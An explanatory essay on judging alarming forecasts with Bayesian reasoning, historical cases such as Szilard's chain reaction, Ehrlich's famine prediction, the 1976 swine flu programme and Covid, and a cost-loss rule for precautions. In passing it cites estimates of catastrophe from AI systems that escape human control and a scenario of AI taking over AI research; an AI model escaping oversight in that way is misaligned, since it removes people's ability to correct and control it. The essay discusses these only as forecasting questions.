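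### How faulty reasoning limits confidence

A calculation can give a result a very high probability and still deserve little confidence. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of an election model that assigns one result a probability of 999,999,999 in a billion. Its user should be much less sure than that, because the chance of a bug in the program is far higher than one in a billion. Even if a bug could have made the figure too low just as easily as too high, doubts about the model should move her back towards 50%, because that is roughly where she would have started without it.

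The same reasoning limits how far an argument can raise the probability of a turning point. Suppose someone finds the case for one completely convincing. Suppose also that he was certain to be convinced if the claim is true, and had a 1 in 50 chance of being convinced if it is false, because of a bias or mistake he hasn't noticed. The Bayes factor of his being convinced is then 1 ÷ (1/50) = 50, however certain he feels.

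| Prior | Highest probability he can justify |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 million |

To raise his probability that we live at a turning point from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, MacAskill would have to be someone who falls for a false case less than once in 11 million times. He doubts that anyone reasons so reliably about the long-run importance of events.

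A person can raise the ceiling by asking someone else to look for the mistake. Suppose the checker would miss it one time in ten. If the checker finds nothing, the factor rises from 50 to 500, and the person who started at 1 in 1,000 can justify a probability of 33%. But if the checker learned the subject from the same books as that person and would miss the mistake nine times in ten, the factor rises only to 56.

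Yudkowsky warns that people who doubt themselves in this way may decide that they belong to the large class of deluded people who think they are important, and then treat every later argument or check as possibly part of the delusion. If they do, they can never find out that they were right. They would do better to name a specific mistake they might have made and look for it.

### Absurdity as evidence

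Most people reject a claim because it sounds absurd, without doing any calculation. Yudkowsky called this habit the absurdity heuristic in a 2007 blog post. It often works, since most claims that clash with everything a person knows are false. But it is a poor guide to the distant future, because much of what is ordinary now would have seemed absurd a century or two ago.

How strongly a sense of absurdity counts against a claim depends on how much more often false claims provoke it than true ones. Suppose a listener finds 95% of false predictions of enormous change absurd, and 70% of true ones. His reaction then has a Bayes factor of only 95 ÷ 70, or about 1.4, against the prediction. A plumber's feeling that a customer's story about a leak can't be right is much stronger evidence, because she has checked many such stories against the pipes. A claim often sounds absurd because it has a low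 prior, so someone who has already given it a prior of 1 in 1,000 would count the same thing twice by marking it down again for sounding strange.

"Heuristics That Almost Always Work", a 2022 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, discusses dismissive experts. One of his examples is a security guard who hears noises at night and always decides it's just the wind. The guard is right 99.9% of the time, but his employer could replace him with a rock with a reassuring message on it. The guard would say the same thing whether or not there were robbers, so his opinion has a Bayes factor of 1, meaning it is no evidence either way. The employer may still feel safer after years of good reports, or after asking ten such guards who all agree. Likewise, a commentator who has dismissed every alarm so far may have an excellent record and yet tell us nothing about the next one.

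Alexander has also defended people who refuse to follow a convincing argument. In "Epistemic Learned Helplessness" he described being persuaded by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. The rebuttals then seemed just as persuasive, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, so he should ignore how convincing they felt and accept what most experts thought. If false arguments persuade someone as often as true ones do, the fact that an argument persuades them is no evidence that it's true (a Bayes factor of 1).

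This seems to me a sensible policy for an outsider, but it relies on experts having examined the arguments. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) are sceptical of many predictions that AI will transform society, but they partly blame universities. The disciplines best equipped to study long-term technological change have often dismissed the subject, especially when the questions seem to come from the technology industry, so the debate has gone on without the rigour of academic discussion and publication. An outsider who defers to academics on this subject may be deferring to people who have never studied it.

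### Expecting to change one's mind

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has used his own mistakes to examine how gut feelings can distort probabilities. In a 2021 report, he gave a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that escape human control. He also gave a 65% chance that AI systems better than people at science, strategy and persuasion would exist by then. Together, these figures implied that if such systems did arrive, he would be about 92% sure that they wouldn't cause a catastrophe. He realised that he didn't expect to be so calm, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

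In his 2023 essay "Predictable updating about AI risk", Carlsmith says he kept having gut reactions to things he already expected. When researchers put 25 artificial agents into a simulated town and had them organise a party, he felt more inclined to think we live in a computer simulation. But he would have thought it very likely that he would eventually see such an experiment, so it should have changed his mind very little. He doesn't conclude that the most frightened judgement is always best. Someone with a phobia of flying knows she will be more afraid on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate of the chance of a crash in advance.

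Mathematically, today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities one might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Carlsmith uses an example from the researcher Katja Grace to show that people can follow this rule and still sometimes predict which way they will change their minds, contrary to what some assume.

A woman is in a boat on a river. She thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall there is big enough to kill her. Her chance of dying is therefore 80% × 10% = 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so.

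| After one mile | Probability of this | Her probability of dying |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 80% | 10% |
| Sign: no waterfall | 20% | 0% |

The average is still 8%, but she can predict that she will probably become more worried, even though she will probably survive. She can't predict that she will become *much* more worried, because if she knows she will put the danger at 50% when no sign appears, she should put it at 80% × 50% = 40% now.

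It also follows that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability for a claim will ever be x times as high. Someone who gives an alarming claim a probability of 0.1% should be at least 90% sure of never reaching 1%. This makes it hard to justify a very low probability while waiting for better evidence. If a sceptic would go to 5% if a leading scientific journal published the argument, and thinks there is a 10% chance that one will, his probability today should be at least 0.5%. The rule applies equally to pessimists, so anyone who is 99.99% certain of disaster should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

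Carlsmith thinks people whose earlier estimate was too low should admit the mistake and move straight to a better one, instead of defending the old number for the sake of consistency. He thinks they should do this even if updating by Bayes' rule would never have produced so large a jump.

### Vague claims and long arguments

Nobody can estimate a Bayes factor without knowing what would make the claim true. One critic of Karnofsky's series complained on a web forum that it never gives a criterion for calling one century more important than another. The critic also objected that the series says this "could" be the most important century and only later attaches probabilities, and that it mixes the definition of the claim with the arguments for it. Readers can then agree with a vague claim even if they would reject most of the precise versions of it.

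The critic also had doubts about the style. Karnofsky often calls his own views "wild", which may make readers less sceptical. Vivid details about digital people and galactic settlement can make a forecast seem more plausible, even though each added detail makes it less probable, because more things have to be true. A commenter replied that these were blog posts, and that Karnofsky hadn't claimed full rigour for them.

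The charge applies most to the phrase "most important century". MacAskill had to invent a measure of influence before he could assess Parfit's similar claim. The charge applies less to Karnofsky's forecast of transformative AI, which has a definition, a deadline and a probability of about two in three.

The economist Philip Trammell has described a different problem with long arguments. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and each reader has a 10% chance of rejecting any given step. Only about 35% of readers will accept all ten. But 90% of readers accept any given step, so believers can tell each sceptic that almost everyone who has considered her objection thinks it is wrong. The believers will feel very secure, even though most readers reject their conclusion. Trammell argues that widespread disbelief is therefore some evidence against such an argument, even when each objection looks weak.

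Fisher and Severini list what someone has to show to justify believing that human-level AI is on the horizon and will transform society. Non-biological intelligence has to be possible, and people have to be able to recognise it. There must also be good reason to think that historical change works in much the same way over the long term, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Anyone who calls the change inevitable has to be certain of all this, and Fisher and Severini think such certainty requires something closer to faith than to science.

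That demand is fair for people who say "inevitable", but it is too strict for someone who gives transformative AI a two in three chance by 2100, since slower progress might also produce it in 75 years. Much weaker evidence would support a 10% chance. The first requirement is also less philosophical than it may appear, because each new AI system is evidence about what machines can do.

Sceptics have to justify their own extrapolations. Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of the idea of endless exponential progress, has fitted S-shaped curves to many trends. In 2005, he projected that internet use would level off at around 72%, though he didn't present this as a strict scientific forecast. Fisher and Severini report that it is now about 92% in the United States and still rising.

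They also worry that belief in a coming transformation reinforces itself. Companies and governments that think human-level AI is inevitable will race to build it first. If it does become inevitable, they argue, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A company's spending therefore makes the technology more likely to arrive, but someone judging the claim shouldn't treat that spending as an independent reason to think the company's original argument was sound.

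### Checking motive, independence and testability

One way to check for motive is to ask what the speaker would have said if the claim were false. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's post, gives the example of someone asking the author whether he is evil, and he says no. Almost anyone would say that, evil or not, so the answer provides roughly one bit of evidence. Similarly, a founder has reason to tell investors that her product will change history whether or not it will, so her saying it is weak evidence.

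The investor Marc Andreessen has said that some of the people who warn about AI are chief executives who want regulation to protect them from competitors. He has invested in AI himself. Financial motives like these make a statement weaker evidence, moving its Bayes factor closer to 1, but they don't make it false.

Statements usually deserve more weight when the speaker gives something up to make them. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 over his fears about the technology, which is stronger evidence of sincerity than a signature on a letter. He could still be wrong, and he has attributed his worry about human extinction to being "mildly depressed".

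Independence is harder to judge, because people rarely list everyone who influenced them. It helps to ask whether the second source would probably have said the same thing even if the first was wrong. For example, a neighbour who bangs on the door because she heard the same smoke alarm would do so even if the alarm was false.

Surveys of experts can have the same weakness. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used surveys to estimate when human-level AI might arrive. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents in the more recent survey came from conferences run by the people who created the polls, and that only 31% of those invited replied. People who already took the idea seriously were probably more likely to answer. If respondents have read the same books, a hundred replies may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

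Testing a claim means writing down what we expect to see, preferably within a year or two, if it is true and what we expect to see if it is false. People neglect the second part. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone who worried about AI violate Bayes' rule by saying that he would accept evidence from the world as a reason for concern, but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort.

Suppose a person gives a claim a 20% chance. She thinks a certain warning sign has a 60% chance of appearing this year if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Her probability should rise to 43% if the sign appears and fall to 11% if it doesn't. It would be inconsistent for her to move to 43% after seeing the sign but stay at 20% after a year without it.

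## Learning from past alarms and past dismissals

We can also judge a claim by how similar ones turned out. People who want action cite the physicists who dismissed atomic energy, while people who want calm cite the predicted famines that never came. To learn from such cases, we have to ask of each one what people knew, what probability was reasonable, what they did, what they spent or gave up, and what happened. The outcome is usually the easiest of these to find out, but it is a poor guide to whether they decided well.

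### A "remote possibility" in 1939

In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed talk of industrial power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read this in a London newspaper, as he recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968). While crossing a street, he realised that if an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. He wrongly suspected that beryllium would do this, because the published mass of helium was incorrect. Other physicists showed no enthusiasm. In December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent on the idea. A few weeks later, he heard that Otto Hahn had split uranium.

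Szilard wanted physicists to keep the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction secret from Germany, and asked Isidor Rabi to speak to Enrico Fermi about it. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When they asked what he meant, he said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, which he put at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if people may die of it. Szilard later said that both he and Fermi had wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, as a careful scientist avoids claiming more than he has shown. Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions, as a careful engineer does when he builds a bridge for loads that will probably never cross it.

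Fermi's doubt was reasonable, since nobody had yet seen uranium give off neutrons when it split. Szilard had reason to put the chance higher, because he expected the fragments to contain more neutrons than they could hold. An inexpensive experiment could settle the question. Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi found them too in his own experiment. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history page, gives the result as about two neutrons for each one absorbed. Fermi had promptly tested the possibility he had put at 10%, but he resisted keeping the work secret. The secrecy effort collapsed when a French team published the same discovery.

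The worst complacency came after the experiments. Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939, and that autumn a government committee promised a few thousand dollars for graphite. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States experimented on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. In June 1940 the committee's chairman dissolved an advisory group that included Szilard and Fermi. He said that if the work failed, Congress might ask why the government had spent so much on the advice of people who weren't long-standing citizens.

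Fermi's team achieved a chain reaction in December 1942, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945. Szilard was right about the physics, but he had wanted to hurry mainly because he feared a German bomb. That was a reasonable fear in 1939, but Germany never built one. Most of the story comes from his own memories, which he recorded about twenty years later.

### Famine and forced sterilisation

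In *The Population Bomb*, the Stanford biologist Ehrlich (1968) wrote that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s. A Pulitzer Center article reports that he later predicted 65 million of the dead would be Americans. According to The Conversation's *A long fuse*, the book sold more than two million copies, and he appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times.

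There was good reason to worry in 1968, because the world's population was growing fast and India had recently been through a food crisis. It would have been reasonable to see a substantial chance of famine in several poor countries, but Ehrlich announced a worldwide disaster as a fact. Haspel (2026), in *The professor who hated babies*, points out that birth rates had already begun to fall as people grew richer, moved to cities and sent more girls to school. Farmers in India were already planting new high-yield wheat. Stewart Brand, the environmentalist and publisher, says in a Retro Report documentary that people concerned about population assumed there was "no way out", and that couples would go on having children until the world was desperate.

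The population has since grown by nearly five billion without a worldwide famine, but many people suffered from the attempts to prevent one. During India's Emergency of 1975–77, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended democratic rights, doctors sterilised an estimated 8 million people, according to Manchester Times' *The long shadow of Paul Ehrlich’s ‘Population Bomb’*. Some accepted money, while officials coerced others. Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* describes how local officials with quotas to meet rounded men up and threatened to take away their jobs, food rations or housing permits unless they agreed to the operation.

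Ehrlich's share of the responsibility is harder to judge. The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* traces the Indian campaign to a chapter in which he suggested sterilising Indian men with three or more children. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, adds that he wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments. So he clearly supported coercion. But India had run a family planning programme since 1952, and Indira Gandhi's son Sanjay drove the campaign because he thought a lower birth rate would ease pressure on land, jobs and housing. Ehrlich helped make coercion respectable, but India might have used it without him.

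The policy would have been a poor answer even to the famine he predicted. Preventing a birth in 1976 would have saved very little food by 1980. To save people from starving within ten years, governments needed more grain and better ways to move it. Believers in the alarm were far too sure of the disaster, and they hardly asked whether the harsh measure they favoured would prevent it.

### A vaccine for a pandemic that never came

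In January 1976, an army recruit with flu at Fort Dix, New Jersey, refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. He had caught a swine flu virus related to the one thought to have caused the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by the US health secretary, reconstructs the government's response.

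By March, investigators knew of one death, 13 sick men and up to 500 infections, all at Fort Dix. They had searched nearby towns, other camps and foreign countries for human-to-human cases and found none. But few people under 50 had any protection against the virus, and leading experts believed that a change this large in its surface proteins always led to a pandemic. Edwin Kilbourne, a prominent flu specialist, argued from three past pandemics that they came every 11 years.

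The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2 and 20%, though Kilbourne thought it very likely. According to *The Swine Flu Affair*, they didn't mention these figures to each other, because they considered them personal judgement, not science. David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), then wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Five days after the meeting, the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, and an official told him it was "unknown". The same day, Mathews told the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans in 1976.

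Mathews had also merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. Suppose an adviser thought the virus had a 2% chance of spreading and, if it spread, a 2% chance of being that deadly. The probability of a repeat of 1918 would be 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. Even if both chances were 20%, it would be only 4%.

In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) blame Mathews's staff for raising fears of another 1918, a parallel they say the CDC had deliberately underemphasised. Yet Sencer's own memo gave the 1918–19 death toll near the top of its list of facts.

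The government had to order the vaccine within about two weeks, because manufacturers grow flu vaccine in hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters they needed to fertilise them. It could decide later whether to vaccinate people, but Sencer combined manufacture and mass vaccination in one proposal, and President Ford accepted it. An adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked at what point they would stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, but he got no answer.

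Sencer's staff did have an argument against stockpiling the vaccine. An injection takes two weeks to give immunity, but an infected person falls ill within days and can carry the virus across the country by plane. Officials also worried about how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

Reuel Stallones, another adviser, explained the committee's logic by considering four cases, a pandemic or no pandemic, each with or without a vaccination programme. In his view, avoidable harm occurred only if there was a pandemic and no programme. Vaccinating everyone therefore looked safe whatever happened, but only because he had assumed that an unnecessary programme would harm nobody.

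The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme harmed some people. Health workers vaccinated 45 million Americans in ten weeks, at a direct cost of about $137 million. Doctors then noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a later review, estimates about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 in all. More than 30 of the vaccinated people who developed the syndrome died, according to History News Network's *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some Lessons*. Officials halted the programme on 16 December. The pandemic never came, and Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes a lasting public backlash against flu vaccination.

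Sencer and Millar still think it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They compare $137 million with the "astronomical" cost of a pandemic. They also argue, correctly, that if the virus had been spreading, the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed the risk of Guillain-Barré. But that argument supports giving the injections once the virus spreads. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg say the government could have made the vaccine at once and waited to give it until a trigger everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Leading sceptics told them they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of the virus reappearing.

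Two months might have been too slow, but in 1918 about four months passed between an early outbreak at an army camp in April and the widespread outbreaks of late summer. Given what people knew in March 1976, ordering the vaccine was reasonable, but committing to inject over 200 million people without saying what would change the plan was an overreaction. It would have been an overreaction even if the pandemic had come.

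### Growthers and base-raters

As Covid-19 spread in early 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen divided the people arguing about it into "growthers" and "base-raters" in his Bloomberg Opinion column *Bill Gates Is Really Worried About the Coronavirus. Here's Why*. Growthers focused on how fast cases were increasing. Some scientists thought the number was doubling about every seven days, and at that rate 1,000 cases become a million in ten weeks. Base-raters asked how often serious pandemics had happened before. They had been rare, and recent outbreaks of SARS and Ebola had mostly petered out.

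Each camp had points in its favour. Cowen noted that doubling can't continue for ever, because people become immune and take precautions. The political scientist Philip Tetlock, who studies unusually accurate forecasters, has shown that base rates are often more reliable than expert opinion. But base-rate thinking failed to predict the 2008 financial crisis. Cowen didn't know which camp was wiser, though he was growing more worried.

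Someone using base rates could have been quite worried too, if they had chosen a suitable reference class. When the World Health Organization (WHO) declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, it had made five such declarations before, none for an outbreak that killed millions of people. The sunrise rule gives the sixth a 1 ÷ (5 + 2) chance of doing so, or about 14%. This is probably too high, since the rule assumes an even chance before any outbreaks have been observed. But half of that is still 7%, without taking into account how fast cases were growing.

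The best forecasters gave little warning of the Covid pandemic. Scott Alexander's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) recounts that on 20 February, Tetlock's "superforecasters" saw only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, which there were. The American stock market had reached a record high on 12 February. Alexander concluded that the scale of the pandemic was very hard to predict, but he blamed officials and journalists for treating something unproven as though it were false. He argued that if they thought a devastating pandemic had a 10% chance, that should have been the headline.

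Alexander gives two journalists as better examples. On 6 February 2020, Kelsey Piper wrote that Covid-19 probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic, but still might. She told people not to mock those who were afraid, and soon afterwards urged readers to buy supplies. Her advice was good even though her forecast leaned the wrong way. Zeynep Tufekci warned about Ebola in 2014, citing an official projection of a million cases, but only about 30,000 people caught it. She later warned about Covid-19 in the same way. Alexander says it would be wrong to count her as right once and wrong once, because both times she was saying that a disaster was likely enough to prepare for.

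His argument is sound if the probability was around 10%, but he reports no survey of experts that found this. The 3% forecast doesn't refute him, since it was about one count on one date, and the pandemic could have arrived a month later. Readers also objected to his praise of "random smart people" online. In Slate Star Codex's *Open Thread 152*, he reported their complaint that some independent epidemiologists had been right early, while many of the people he admired came round only in late February or early March.

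On 4 February 2020, a friend asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson how worried she should be about the new coronavirus. He took two minutes to reply that ordinary flu was a much greater risk for now, but that the virus was worth watching. By the end of March, both of her parents had Covid-19. In *On “armchair epidemiology”* (2020), Aaronson apologised to her and blamed himself. He wrote that his reply had been "correct" in a strict sense, and that his failing was probably more emotional than intellectual. By mid-to-late February he accepted that millions might die, but he took a few more weeks to feel that this called for dropping everything else.

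Some of his readers recognised this. One had told colleagues in mid-February that a large physics conference should be cancelled, and his head of department accused him of "fear-mongering" in front of everyone. Another had worked out in March that 3 million Americans could die, but this sounded so crazy that he publicly predicted 30,000 and admitted he was "chickening out".

In his post, Aaronson also wrote the email he wished he had sent, telling his friend in capital letters to get her parents somewhere safe, stock up on food and masks, and sell all her shares. He chose this advice because it would have looked better in hindsight. Buying food and masks would have been sensible on 4 February, but selling all her shares would have been a large bet on something he then had no good reason to expect.

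### When prevention works

The WHO estimates that the pandemic led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. Had governments stopped the virus in February, there would have been no such figure, and many people would have called the measures hysterical. This is now often known as the prevention paradox: if people prevent a disaster, the alarm looks false. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose originally used the term for something else, a measure that helps a population a great deal but offers little to each person in it.)

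The year-2000 computer problem is the usual example. To save memory, many programmers had stored years as two digits, so their software would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers knew the date of the failure and could test a system by setting its clock forward. Many unrepaired programs were almost certain to go wrong, but it was much less clear that power grids and banks would collapse together, as some people feared. The research firm Gartner estimated beforehand that repairs would cost 300 to 600 billion dollars worldwide.

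Very little went wrong when the date changed to 2000. There were some real failures, such as a hospital computer in Sheffield that miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong results in a test for Down's syndrome. Engineers take the lack of trouble as proof that they did their job. Critics reply that Italy and South Korea started late, spent much less, and also had few problems. That comparison is useful evidence but doesn't settle the matter, because those countries could use software others had repaired and copy methods others had developed. It suggests that the essential repairs were worth making and that some of the spending was unnecessary.

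The Ebola projection that Tufekci cited described what might happen if the response didn't improve. The response did improve, so the low number of cases doesn't show that the projection was wrong. Ehrlich has no such defence, because he said it was too late to prevent the famine. The vaccine can't have stopped swine flu in 1976, because the virus had vanished months before the injections began.

### Which stories people retell

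We hear about past alarms mainly because someone found them worth retelling. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which warns about advanced AI, repeats the exchange about Fermi's 10%. People who distrust alarms prefer to cite Ehrlich. Neither group has much reason to mention an alarm that only a few people raised or ignored and that was later forgotten.

Suppose there have been 1,000 alarms, of which 10 were true. If all 10 true ones become famous, along with 10 spectacular false ones, someone who reads about famous alarms will think alarms come true half the time, when the real rate is 1%. Famous dismissals are misleading in the same way, because hardly anyone records the thousands of times an official correctly said there was nothing to worry about.

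David Karger, another computer scientist, put this objection to Aaronson, who had recommended listening to the contrarians who were right about Covid-19. Karger asked how many supposedly unreliable people had been wrong this time. If enough people guess, some will be right by luck. Aaronson replied that the people who were right still deserved more trust, especially if their reasons and practical advice were good, and that those who were wrong deserved less. This is fair, but it requires knowing before the outcome who all the guessers were. Szilard's foresight would seem less impressive if people retelling his story mentioned that he had bet on beryllium and then given up.

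Lists of past alarms also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write the list. Our survival so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. But this doesn't excuse every failed prophecy. If the dangers had been as great as some prophets claimed, we would expect to find many more disasters that killed a large part of humanity but left survivors to describe them.

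Even a complete list would mislead readers who judged each decision by its result. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a doctor who decided to operate, and told some people that the patient lived and others that he died. People rated the decision as worse when he died, although the doctor had known the same things in both cases. Readers with this outcome bias would fault Sencer because swine flu didn't spread, and would have praised him if it had. His mistake was to skip Alexander's question, and he made it before anyone knew whether the flu would spread.

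### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts and skilled forecasters, concluded in 2026 that recent results on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years, and found that progress was slower than it had predicted. This finding deserves some weight because people usually have a motive to grade themselves generously.

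Forecasters on the website Metaculus have also pushed back their dates since early 2025. In July 2026, they expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first "general AI system" in October 2032.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. An AI system can improve at test problems faster than experts expect and still take longer than enthusiasts expect to do a researcher's whole job. Moving a predicted date later also doesn't mean the forecast has failed yet, since the event may still happen before or after that date. These forecasts are all about what AI systems can do and when. They don't test whether such systems will cause a catastrophe or decide the course of history, so nobody has a track record on that claim.

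### How often each error happens

Past cases are too few, and chosen too selectively by the people who retell them, to show how often people accept alarms too readily or dismiss them too readily. They do show that people make both errors, and that they can make either one whether or not the alarm comes true.

| Case | Probability one could have defended at the time | Did it happen? | Main error |
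|---|---|---|---|
| A chain reaction in uranium, early 1939 | 10% or more | Yes | Complacency: months with almost no experiments after the early results |
| Famine killing hundreds of millions, 1968 | Far from certain | No | Overreaction: support for forced sterilisation |
| A swine flu pandemic, March 1976 | 2 to 20% | No | Overreaction: mass vaccination without a trigger |
| Widespread software faults in 2000 | Near certain without repairs | Only a few | Probably some unnecessary spending |
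| A Covid-19 pandemic, early February 2020 | Around 10% | Yes | Complacency: waiting for proof |

To measure how often alarms prove right, someone has to list them before knowing the outcomes. The WHO's emergency declarations come close to such a list. It declared eight emergencies between 2009 and 2024, and one of them, Covid-19, killed millions of people. That suggests a rate of about one in eight for this kind of alarm, with a wide margin of error, though the response to the others may have kept some of them small. No comparable list exists for claims that an age will decide the whole future. Such claims have been common for thousands of years and none has clearly come true, but many were too vague to check.

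Even with a good count of false alarms, we couldn't tell how often people overreact. If people prepare whenever a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, and their probabilities are accurate, we should expect about nine in ten of their alarms to be false even though they are judging the risks well. To find the overreactions, we would have to know what people gave up for each precaution and whether they stopped when the evidence changed. Complacency is even harder to count, because someone who ignores a 10% danger escapes harm nine times in ten, and usually nobody records it.

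## Deciding how much precaution a probability justifies

Whether to ignore a 10% danger depends on what a precaution would cost and how much loss it would prevent. Meteorologists have studied this choice since at least 1922, when the Swedish scientist Anders Ångström wrote about it, because people who use forecasts have to decide whether to grit a road or cover a crop before they know what the weather will be. *Predictability and economic value* explains their standard tool, the cost-loss model, which works equally well for other dangers.

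### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and completely prevents a loss L, which will otherwise happen with probability p. Someone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't take it pays L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which is p × L on average. The precaution is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than p × L. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

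take the precaution if p > C/L

Suppose a family can spend $100 on food, water and a camping stove, which would save them $2,000 in hotel bills and other costs if a storm cut off their power for a week. The supplies are worth buying if the chance of such a storm is above 100 ÷ 2,000, or 5%. If the family thinks the chance this winter is 8%, they should buy the supplies, even though they are 92% sure they won't need them. Over 100 winters like this one, buying new supplies every time would cost $10,000, while going without would cost about 8 × $2,000, or $16,000.

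The threshold varies widely between precautions. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss and is worth taking when the forecast probability exceeds 10%. A city that can avoid $1 million of disruption by paying snowplough crews $4,000 in overtime should do so when the probability of that disruption exceeds 0.4%. So no single probability makes a danger "serious". At 8%, the family should buy the supplies but not a $1,000 generator that would prevent the same $2,000 loss, because the generator's threshold is 50%. Once they have the supplies, they should weigh the generator's cost against only the loss that the supplies wouldn't prevent.

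Dollars are a good enough measure of a loss that a family could recover from. But a family that lost a $300,000 house would suffer far more than 100 times as much as one that lost $3,000, which is why people sensibly insure their houses even though insurers charge more than they expect to pay out. L should therefore measure how bad the loss would be rather than its dollar value. Most of the harm from a danger that could kill people or end a civilisation has no market price.

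### When a precaution only partly works

Many precautions prevent only part of the loss, and some do harm of their own. Let e be the share of the loss that a measure prevents, and H the harm it causes whether or not the danger arrives. The measure saves e × L if the danger arrives, so it is worth taking if

p > (C + H) / (e × L)

Suppose a flood would do $2 million of damage to a riverside town, and the council could hire a temporary barrier for $300,000. The barrier would also close the main street, which would cost the shops $120,000.

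| What the council assumes | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The barrier keeps out all the damage and harms nobody | 300,000 ÷ 2,000,000 | 15% |
| It keeps out only 60% of the damage | 300,000 ÷ 1,200,000 | 25% |
| It keeps out 60%, and the shops lose $120,000 | 420,000 ÷ 1,200,000 | 35% |
| It keeps out only 20%, and the shops lose $120,000 | 420,000 ÷ 400,000 | Over 100% |

In the last case, the council shouldn't hire the barrier even if the river is certain to flood. The council should look for something that works better, such as moving people and stock upstairs.

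People usually argue about p when they debate an alarm, but mistakes about e and H can matter just as much. For forced sterilisation in the 1970s, e was tiny and H was enormous, so even the certainty of famine wouldn't have justified it. When Reuel Stallones argued for vaccinating everyone against swine flu in 1976, he effectively set H to zero. If the cost is also small compared with the deaths from a pandemic, almost any probability seems high enough to justify vaccination.

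### When nobody knows the probability

The rule needs a probability, and some people deny that anyone can supply one for a new technology. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argued this about the danger that advanced AI will destroy humanity. The essay first appeared on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in March 2023 as "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history".

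Cowen pointed out that nobody at the start of the printing press or fossil fuel eras had much idea what changes would follow. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. He called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", but thought the same of every other future one might imagine. He also thought that people become more pessimistic the longer they discuss the future, because it is easier to describe how everything gets destroyed than how a changed world would hold together.

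Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He defined the safe uncertainty fallacy as arguing that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Suppose astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that would hardly be a reason to relax. Alexander couldn't tell what the strongest version of Cowen's argument was, so he considered three:

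- *Things rarely kill humanity, so we should keep to that low base rate unless we have strong evidence.* But there is no base rate for alien starships. For AI, one person can count about a hundred major inventions since farming began, none of which killed everyone. Another can count about a dozen times when a more intelligent human-like species replaced its predecessor.
- *There are a hundred possible outcomes, and extinction is only one of them, so its probability is about 1%.* This assumes that all the outcomes on the list are equally likely. Anyone could make the danger look smaller by adding more harmless outcomes to the list.
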